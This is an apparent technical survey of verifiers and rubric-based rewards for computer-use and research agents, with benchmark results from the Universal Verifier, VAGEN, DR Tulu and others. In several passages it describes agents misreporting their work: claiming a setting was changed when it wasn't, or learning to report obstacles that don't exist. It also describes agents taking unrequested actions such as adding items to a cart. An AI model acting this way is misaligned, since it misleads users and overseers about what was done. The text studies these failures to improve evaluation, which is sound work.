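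A separate step looks for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the cart. The verifier adds such actions to the rubric as new criteria and deducts points according to their severity.

In the last scoring step, the verifier decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. It then reports where and how the attempt went wrong. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, many of which can run at the same time. Developers can repeat the last scoring steps and use the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

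### Good work that ends in failure

The Universal Verifier returns two rewards. The process reward is the share of the available points that the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. Rosset and colleagues assume that users would forgive small discrepancies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but would not forgive the agent for adding a warranty they didn't request.

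The two rewards differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success. Examples are a CAPTCHA, a login page for which the agent has no password, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant. The process reward doesn't penalize these failures. It does penalize avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information, ignoring an available filter or giving up after one try. Applied to the refund example, the rules give these results:

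| Attempt | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| The refund page is down, and the agent reports this clearly | Full | 0 |
| The refund page is down, but the agent makes the refund another permitted way | Full | 1 |
| The agent refunds the wrong order | Reduced | 0 |
| The agent makes the refund but also signs the customer up for a newsletter | Reduced | 0 |

A policy trained only on the outcome reward would get the same score for reporting a broken page as for refunding the wrong order. A policy trained only on the process reward could learn to report obstacles that don't exist, so the verifier has to check the screenshots for any obstacle it reports. This process reward is one number for the whole attempt, though it's also possible to score each step separately.

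### Faults in the rubrics

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development. The old rubrics often included criteria for things the user never requested. For example, when a user asked the agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, the old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs.

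| Criterion | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for a performer on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Choice of songs | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | Not included |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | Not included |
| Links to the songs | 0/1 | Not included |
| Total | 5/9 (56%) | 5/6 (83%) |

In their tests, Rosset and colleagues counted a process reward of at least 0.8 as a success, so removing the three invented requirements turned a failure into a success.

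Another fault was penalizing the same mistake several times. One task asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The new rubric deducts points for the wrong name but not for the search that followed, because the search was reasonable given what the agent believed. The outcome is still a failure, since the user gets the wrong number.

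Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. A user asked an agent to find the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on given dates, or to say if there were no flights. In the rubric, running the search was worth two points, checking whether flights existed was worth seven, and finding the seat price was worth four. Flights did exist, and the agent scored 10 out of 13. If there had been none, the verifier would have removed the price criterion, and the same search and check would have scored 9 out of 9.

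### How accurate the Universal Verifier is

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 attempts, and annotators hired through Browserbase labeled another 106. The two sets make up the benchmark CUAVerifierBench. The table gives the results for the outcome reward, with the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR).

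| Verifier | Model | Kappa, 140 attempts | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 attempts | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
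| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed attempt, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. These rejections matter most on hard tasks. When an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, rejecting 32% of the successes raises the share of eight-attempt GRPO groups with no rewarded success from 43% to 57%.

Both sets of labels probably make the verifier look more accurate than it is. Its developers used the 140 attempts to compare successive versions, so they may have tuned it to those attempts. For the 106 attempts, the annotators gave their final labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores. Against the labels they gave before seeing these, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and its false negative rate was 0.62, though its false positive rate was still low, at 0.05.

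The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments after seeing the verifier's verdict, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected oversights. One annotator had accepted the used Porsche an agent picked as the cheapest that met certain conditions, but the verifier found a cheaper one in the same search results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The final labels support this, but on the labels made before annotators saw the verdict, two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, well above the verifier's 0.39.

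Different guidelines can also lead people to label the same attempt differently. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labeled successful, and would have labeled eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to pick the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it picked one that showed a phone screen.

### What a stronger model changes

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 increased their strictness more than their accuracy. On the 140 attempts, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's evaluator fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 because it rejected 57% of the successful attempts. On the 106 attempts, kappa rose for both judges but remained well below the Universal Verifier's.

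Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design, but their other experiments suggest that the model matters too. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, the Universal Verifier's kappa on the 140 attempts was 0.53, clearly better than the 0.31 for WebVoyager's evaluator using the same model. But its false positive rate was 0.36, so the near-zero rate requires a strong model as well as the longer procedure. The model also affects the balance between false positives and false negatives. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics, scoring with GPT-5.1 gave a kappa of 0.74 and error rates of 0.12 and 0.14, while scoring with GPT-5.2 gave a kappa of 0.68, no false positives and a false negative rate of 0.28.

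An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on the verifier. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager's tasks was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own evaluator and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably between the two, because WebVoyager's evaluator passes many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

The Universal Verifier has about 2,000 lines of prompts, which one expert refined over three weeks. Rosset and colleagues gave a coding agent the design principles and had it write the prompts from scratch. The agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in about a day, mostly through small corrections for individual errors. The expert made more progress with general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

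### When no screenshot shows the answer

Even a perfect reading of the screenshots can't establish what they don't show. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a revised version of OSWorld. A user asked the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel, where the switch was off, and clicked. The panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent then said it had turned the setting on.

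Cui and colleagues built a verifier called VAGEN that can operate the computer after the agent stops. In one case, the agent was supposed to turn on Do Not Disturb. VAGEN looked at the screenshots from before and after the agent's click but could not tell whether the click had worked. It then took a new screenshot, which showed a notification that Do Not Disturb should have hidden. After opening and closing the wrong menu, it found the notification panel and saw that the switch was still off. It confirmed this with terminal commands and marked the attempt as a failure.

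VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning because these often contain false statements. If this evidence isn't enough, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. It operates the software or runs commands only if the screenshots aren't enough either.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the agent and the verifier, VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of attempts. The same model reached 84.7% when it could read only the actions and the last 15 screenshots. ProRe, an earlier verifier that also operates the software but makes less use of the trajectory, reached 87.3%. Measured against the benchmark's own checkers instead of human labels, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1%. It fell to 78.5% when VAGEN couldn't interact with the computer, and to 80.5% when it couldn't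 open earlier screenshots.

Cui and colleagues also used VAGEN's verdicts as rewards in GRPO training on 6,000 synthetic tasks. The policy, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, improved from 22.4% to 34.3% on the revised OSWorld, compared with 30.5% when trained with ProRe's rewards. This is direct evidence that a better verifier can train a better agent, but the rewards were expensive. With 16 attempts per task, VAGEN had to judge 96,000 attempts. When it judged this policy on the benchmark, it took about 15 steps per attempt. At that rate, judging the training attempts would take a large commercial model about 1.5 million steps.

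A verifier that operates the software can change the result it is checking, for example by saving a file that the agent had left unsaved. Cui and colleagues recommend running such a verifier in an isolated environment with limited permissions. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) can look at the recorded trajectory, the live screen or stored data such as files and settings. It can also write a small checker that runs a series of permitted read operations and tests whether the results meet a condition. This gives it some of the precision of a state verifier without requiring a developer to write a check for every task.

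### Learning what to check and when to stop

A separate project with the same name, *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), trains a small model to direct the inspection. This model, the judge, reads the task, the list of actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five criteria and marks each as met, failed or uncertain. A second model, the *probe*, operates the software to investigate the uncertain criteria, in at most two rounds of up to 15 steps each. Training changes only the judge, so any improvement comes from its choices.

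The judge's instructions can determine whether the probe finds anything. In one task, the agent had to disable a feature called Presenter Console, and no screenshot showed the setting. An untrained judge's instructions were only to confirm that the feature was off, and after nine steps the probe still hadn't found the setting. The trained judge's instructions also gave the setting's location, under Tools and then Options, and the probe found it in two steps.

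The judge must also stop checking once it has enough evidence. If a task requires speaker notes on every slide, one slide without notes proves failure. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it had the probe compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes and stopped once the probe found one.

Training such a judge with GRPO would require several inspections of the same final state. An agent can start a task many times from the same saved state, but each final state comes from a single, partly random run. Repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different state, and two states with identical screenshots can differ in ways that matter, such as unsaved edits. The first inspection may also change the state before the second. Wang and colleagues therefore inspect each final state once and compare the judge's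 reward with the average across a batch of different tasks and attempts.

With only one inspection per state, training can't compare a verdict reached with the probe to one reached without it. The reward has to encourage the right choice instead:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

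Suppose the judge would be right 90% of the time with the probe. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.60. Without the probe, its expected reward is higher only if it is right more than about 76% of the time. The reward therefore trains the judge to use the probe when the screenshots leave real doubt.

Before this training, the judge learned from about 1,270 examples in which a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, gave the correct verdict. All the training tasks came from OSWorld. The table shows how often different judges, using the same probe on each benchmark, agreed with the benchmark's own checker.

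| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| GPT-5.4, with two examples in the prompt | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |
| Kimi-K2.6, untrained | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

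On average, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge did better than much larger models, and it used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples. But on OSWorld it was practically level with GPT-5.4, and on the web tasks training added only 1.25 points. Two rounds of probing raised the trained judge's agreement on OSWorld from 74.09% to 82.00%.

The benchmarks' checkers supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the judge may have learned some of their mistakes. The test also excluded attempts whose results varied across six repetitions, which are the cases where a verifier might have the most trouble.

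Wang and colleagues trained an agent with GRPO, using the judge's verdicts as rewards. They counted how many of 280 OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The agent had trained on 206 of them, and the other 74 required several applications.

| Source of rewards | Solved, all 280 tasks | Solved, 74 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.93% | 17.57% |
| Untrained judge with probe | 45.71% | 20.27% |
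| Trained judge with probe | 47.14% | 22.97% |

The gain of 3.21 points amounts to nine more tasks, and the trained judge's lead over the untrained one amounts to only four. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the trained judge is useful as a source of rewards.

While this agent was training, the judge used the probe on only about 4% of attempts, so nearly all the rewards came from recorded evidence. The judge agreed with OSWorld's checkers 81.4% of the time. Its false negative rate was 4.6%, so most of the disagreements must have been attempts that the judge rewarded and the checkers failed. These made up at least 13 of every 100 attempts. Some of the rewards may have been correct, since OSWorld's checkers also reject valid work.

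## Grading research reports

When an agent uses software through its screen, a verifier can inspect the software afterwards. But the evidence behind a research report is spread across many websites and may change after the agent reads it. Some qualities of a good report, such as the strength of its argument, can't be looked up.

### What a verifier can look up

| Question about the report | What can decide it |
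|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | A program that opens the link |
| Does a figure match its source? | A program in simple cases, otherwise a judge |
| Does the cited page support the claim? | A judge that reads the page |
| Is the claim true? | A judge that searches for other sources |
| Does the report cover what matters? | A judge with a list of expected content |
| Does it combine its sources into a sound conclusion? | An expert, or a judge with less reliable results |
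| Does it offer an original idea? | An expert who knows the field |

A report could pass the first four checks by making a few safe claims and leaving out everything difficult. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRBench Pro* that fact checks can't penalize missing knowledge. The reward therefore also needs criteria for coverage and reasoning, where agents often fail. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research agents on 101 requests with 2,593 expert-written criteria. Between 45% and 50% of the failures involved combining information from several sources or meeting unstated expectations, such as mentioning side effects when explaining a medical treatment.

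Judges also agree less about reasoning than about content. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges had a kappa of 0.71 on whether a report contained particular analyses, but a median kappa of 0.16 on general rules about whether its claims and calculations were valid.

### One claim through a citation check

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent partly with a citation reward. A language model first splits the report into claims. For each claim with a citation, a judge gives two scores:

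- Support, r, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
- Relevance, p, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

The claim's score is 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both values are 0. A claim that needs a citation but has none also scores 0. The reward for the whole report is:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to text the agent retrieved

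Suppose a country's kettle sales rose 12% last year, and a report's only claim is about this increase. The last column shows the expected result of a reliable fact check that ignores the citation.

| Claim | Cited text | r | p | Citation reward | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 12% | An official page that gives 12% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Sales rose 12% | A real page about kettles with no sales figures | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Pass |
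| Sales rose 12% | A source the agent invented | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Sales rose 21% | A real blog post that wrongly gives 21% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Fail |

The false claim with a real source gets full marks, while the true claim with the wrong source gets 0.4. The reward measures whether a reader can trace a claim, which is useful, but not whether the claim is true.

Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *DREAM* with 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that both had supporting sources. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, a citation-based score stayed the same, but the score from a verifier that searched for other evidence fell roughly in line with the share of false claims.

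### Checking claims against other sources

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that reads the whole report for context, then searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. It asks follow-up questions about each document, because summaries can leave out the detail that decides whether a claim holds. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

On 621 claims from 15 research reports, this verifier was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Older fact-checkers, which compare claims with short search excerpts, were 52.5% to 58.5% accurate. With GPT-4.1, the new verifier cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a GRPO group of eight reports with 100 claims each would cost about $930. Checking related claims ten at a time would lower this to about $170, but it reduced accuracy to 76.3%.

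Human experts can't easily provide the correct answers for such tests. PhD-level specialists, working alone on reports in their own fields, correctly judged only 60.8% of 143 hidden test claims. Of these claims, 120 contained planted errors, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the flawed claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI verifiers. In the first round, a correct AI verdict led them to fix a mistake on 22.4% of the claims, and a wrong one misled them on 2.8%. Two of the three rounds used versions of the verifier under test, so the final labels may favor it.

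DREAM uses search to write the criteria as well as to check claims. One request was for an update on the deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. A fixed rubric from another benchmark checked whether the report gave the deadline, so an outdated report could pass with an old date. DREAM's rubric checked for the current deadline, January 23, 2026.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this on 20 fast-changing topics. DREAM's average coverage score was 79.35 for up-to-date reports, 44.80 for reports with information only up to January 2025, and 22.34 for those with information only up to January 2024. The other benchmark's comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the up-to-date reports and 50.04 for the January 2025 ones.

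Another test of DREAM added circular arguments and unsupported claims to reports on ten topics. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average, compared with 9% for the other benchmark. These tests were small and used planted faults. People also rated DREAM's criteria highly, but those ratings don't show how often experts would agree with its verdicts on ordinary reports.

### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

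During training, the policy starts to write things that the rubric's author didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds a remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition useful and the second a distraction.

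The first addition is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A judge without search could easily reward it as a valuable new fact. The risk is greater with research reports, because an agent that searches the web will find studies published after the judge's training, and the judge may be unable to tell them from invented ones.

A fixed rubric can also become too easy. *RARE* (2026) trained a policy to write scripts and recorded when all eight attempts at a task first got full credit on a criterion. More of the initial criteria reached this point as training went on, and the increase was faster later on. A criterion that every attempt meets has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

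Changing the rubric during training makes progress harder to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that a higher score may then come from the new criteria instead of a better policy. Developers can avoid this by regularly testing the policy on a separate, fixed benchmark.

### How DR Tulu updates its rubrics

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate about 16,000 example trajectories, most of them by GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, using rubrics that change during training:

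1. Before training, a program searches for documents relevant to each question, and a language model uses them to write the initial criteria. These stay in use throughout training. About 4,000 questions came from *Rubrics as Rewards* and kept their existing rubrics as the initial criteria.
2. The policy makes eight attempts at a question, using real search tools.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, the search results they collected and the current criteria. It can then add positive criteria, for strengths or new information in some attempts, and negative criteria, for faults.
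4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The rubric reward is the weighted sum of these scores divided by the sum of the positive weights, and GRPO uses it to update the policy.
5. A program drops any added criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same. It ranks the other added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up.

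The full reward also includes the citation reward, a reward for correct formatting and one for making up to three searches.

The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight attempts meet a criterion, but 0.33 if only one does. The ranking therefore favors criteria that split the group evenly, and it may drop one that rewards a rare but valuable discovery.

This method partly solves the problem of unfamiliar facts, because GPT-4.1 has the text the agent found. If one attempt finds an important study, a new criterion can reward that attempt and any later ones that use the study. Shao and colleagues had a model with web search check the criteria. It found that 52% of the evolving criteria made specific factual claims, compared with 22% of those written without search, and it found no errors in the claims it could verify. A false but convincing page could still lead to a false criterion.

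A small experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how the negative criteria work. They trained a model on a single request for a survey of a research field. The initial rubric's only criterion was identifying the first paper on the method. Some attempts unexpectedly contained Python code, which this rubric didn't penalize. When the rubric could evolve, GPT-4.1 added criteria penalizing irrelevant code, and attempts containing it became less common.

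### What the changing criteria contributed

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks that require long answers about science, health and general topics. Language models graded the answers, mostly with rubrics that people had written or checked.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 |
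| Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 65.8 |

Reinforcement learning added 11.7 points, which brought a small model to the level of much larger commercial systems of 2025. But the changing criteria account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison, average scores were up to 2 points lower when training used only the initial criteria, though the gap widened as training continued.

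The source of the initial criteria also mattered. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with rubrics written for each question without search, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on search results.

Other studies found small benefits from updating rubrics. In *RARE*, an updated rubric's advantage over the original grew from 0.12 points after 5 training steps to 0.79 after 20. *EvoRubric* (2026) compared fixed rubrics with ones that another model updated during training. Updating the rubrics raised the average score from 52.90 to 53.19 in one set of tests and from 59.05 to 59.07 in another.

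DR Tulu's gains didn't require a judge stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the criteria, the average score rose by 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, versus 5.7 with the GPT models.

Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped. They also found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't necessarily do best on the benchmarks.

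### New criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei and colleagues also add criteria during training, but they do so by comparing pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences that matter and turns them into weighted criteria. It does this for eight pairs per question. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to supplement the human-written rubric.

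They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general requests for the first three columns of the table and on expert science and mathematics questions for the last.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| With criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

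Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better than criteria drawn from single answers on every test, probably because comparing answers helps the model see what separates a good one from a weaker one. But the gain on AlpacaEval over the human-written rubric falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198.

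Unlike DR Tulu, this method doesn't use search. The instructions also require o3-mini to base new criteria only on the answers, not on its own knowledge. So it can detect that one answer has an extra fact, but it has no outside evidence that the fact is true.

### Research plans and rubrics taken from papers

The best test of a research plan is to carry it out, but that is too slow and expensive for training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to extract a research goal, a reference plan and ten criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers. The policy, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal.

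The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, but it was also given the criteria and the reference plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. Plans longer than 750 words were penalized, because longer plans tend to meet more criteria.

Human graders also found an improvement. For 100 new goals, three experts each compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plan. They also considered 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. But they preferred the trained model's plans only 36.4% of the time for feasibility and 43.7% of the time for clarity about how to carry them out. No one carried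 out the plans, so the experts' preferences are also only a proxy for good research.

The gains also appeared when stronger models graded the plans, but only up to a point in training. Graded by a panel of three leading models, the plans showed relative improvements of 10% to 15% across machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The original judge's scores kept rising during training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Claude's ratings for cost-efficiency also fell while the training judge's rose, which fits the experts' low ratings for feasibility.

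Imitation failed here, though it had helped DR Tulu a great deal. Training a smaller policy to copy the reference plans lowered the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. The reference plans were often vague summaries, so the policy learned their style but began to miss explicit requirements.

### How closely judges match experts

These studies measured agreement between judges and people. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, such as "met" and "unmet".

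| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether a report met each criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Sharma and colleagues | The same, with "partially met" allowed | Macro-F1 of 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Goel and colleagues | How two research plans compared | Kappa of 0.30 |
| *VADE* (2026) | Whether a finance or law answer met each requirement | 96.7%, kappa of 0.77 |
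| *VADE* | Whether the answer met all its requirements | 81.7%, kappa of 0.63 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report covered particular relationships between topics | Macro-F1 of 0.893 |

Agreement is highest when the judge answers narrow questions and has supporting evidence. *DRBench Pro* bases each criterion on a relationship documented in Wikipedia, and *VADE* gives its judge a reference analysis and the evidence behind it. Agreement is much lower when the judge decides which of two plans is better. The studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much judges improved between 2025 and 2026.

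Allowing "partially met" seems to make verdicts less reliable, although a third option lowers macro-F1 even for a judge that guesses.

The wording of the criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, agreement on met-or-unmet verdicts differed by at most four points among three leading models. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points. But when a language model expanded the experts' criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, when random verdicts would score about 0.5.

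## Partial credit for unfinished tasks

A verifier checks which requirements an attempt meets, and the developer then chooses how to combine the results into a score. This choice matters most for long tasks, which agents often leave unfinished.

### Four scores for the same attempt

Suppose that in the refund example, issuing the refund is worth three points and each of the other seven requirements is worth one, for a total of ten. One agent reads the refund policy, adds a row to the spreadsheet and sends the customer a polite email, but never issues the refund. It earns six points, losing three for the missing refund and one because the amount in the email doesn't match any refund. A second agent does everything correctly except add the spreadsheet row, so it earns nine.

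In the table, f is the share of points earned. C is 1 if the attempt meets both requirements (one correct refund and no changes to other records) and 0 otherwise.

| Scoring method | Formula | No refund | No spreadsheet row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | C | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted fraction | f | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fraction with a completion bonus | 0.5f + 0.5C | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Required conditions first | f if they all hold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

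The weighted fraction gives a fairly high score to an agent that tells a customer about money that will never arrive. The completion bonus halves both scores but leaves the first agent with two-thirds of the second agent's score. Required conditions score the two attempts much as the shop's owner would. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, applies the same idea at every level of a tree of criteria, where critical criteria must be met before the scores are averaged. A developer has to use such conditions sparingly, because making every requirement a condition makes the scoring all or nothing again.

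Grouping the requirements also changes the score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that collect and organize information, divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into steps. The refund task could have four checkpoints: the shop's records (two requirements), the spreadsheet (one), the email (four) and the policy check (one). An attempt whose only fault is a wrong amount in the email scores 0.75 if a checkpoint counts only when all its steps are correct, 0.88 if every step counts equally, and 0.94 if the score is the average, across checkpoints, of the fraction of steps that are correct.

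### Two benchmarks that report both scores

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, uses the completion-bonus formula in the table. Each task has several checkpoints, worth different numbers of points. The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with the formula. It therefore earned an average of about 48% of the points per task, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't complete.

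Checkpoints can penalize an agent for taking an unexpected route. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which builds on TheAgentCompany's scheme, partly remedies this. If the final file is correct, the agent also gets credit for earlier checkpoints such as reading the inputs, even when the trajectory lacks the keyword the checker looks for.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The first OSWorld scored tasks as pass or fail, so an agent that missed only the last step got the same zero as one that did nothing. The new version tests the computer's final state against all the checkpoints, so the agent can work in any order. Programs decide most of the score, and a judge with yes-or-no checklists decides 11.53%.

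| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so the two measures rank these agents differently. None of the models whose results the paper plots by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

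Scores have risen since June 2026, but their meaning depends on which measure they use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about 18 points if these are partial scores, and by 52 if they are completion rates. Epoch AI plots the completion rate in its chart of the benchmark and keeps the partial score in the underlying data.

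Some benchmarks set no standard for completing a task. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate research papers, reports a weighted rubric score with no pass mark, while OSWorld 2.0 counts only a score of 1 as success (*AgentTime*, 2026).

### Learning from a group of failures

In training, partial credit is useful mainly because it can rank failed attempts. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail the refund task, and only one issues the refund. The table shows the advantage each attempt would get.

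| Attempts | Points | All or nothing | Weighted fraction | Required conditions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issues the refund but forgets the spreadsheet | 9 | 0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Four send the email but issue no refund | 6 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Two read the policy, fill in the spreadsheet and stop | 3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| One does nothing | 1 | 0 | −1.7 | −0.4 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives the policy no training signal here, because all eight attempts score zero. The weighted fraction does give a signal, but part of it is wrong, because it makes the four misleading emails more likely. It also gives a point to the agent that does nothing, for leaving other records unchanged. A completion bonus would give the same advantages as the plain fraction, since no attempt is complete and halving every score doesn't change the ranking or the relative distances. Required conditions reinforce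 only the attempt with the refund, but if that attempt had been missing from the group, all eight would have tied at zero again.

Researchers at the investment company Vanguard measured how often finer scores break ties (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). They trained a small Qwen model to rewrite questions before a search engine receives them. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning and its important names. A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines this rubric score with a graded measure of how well the search results contain the answer.

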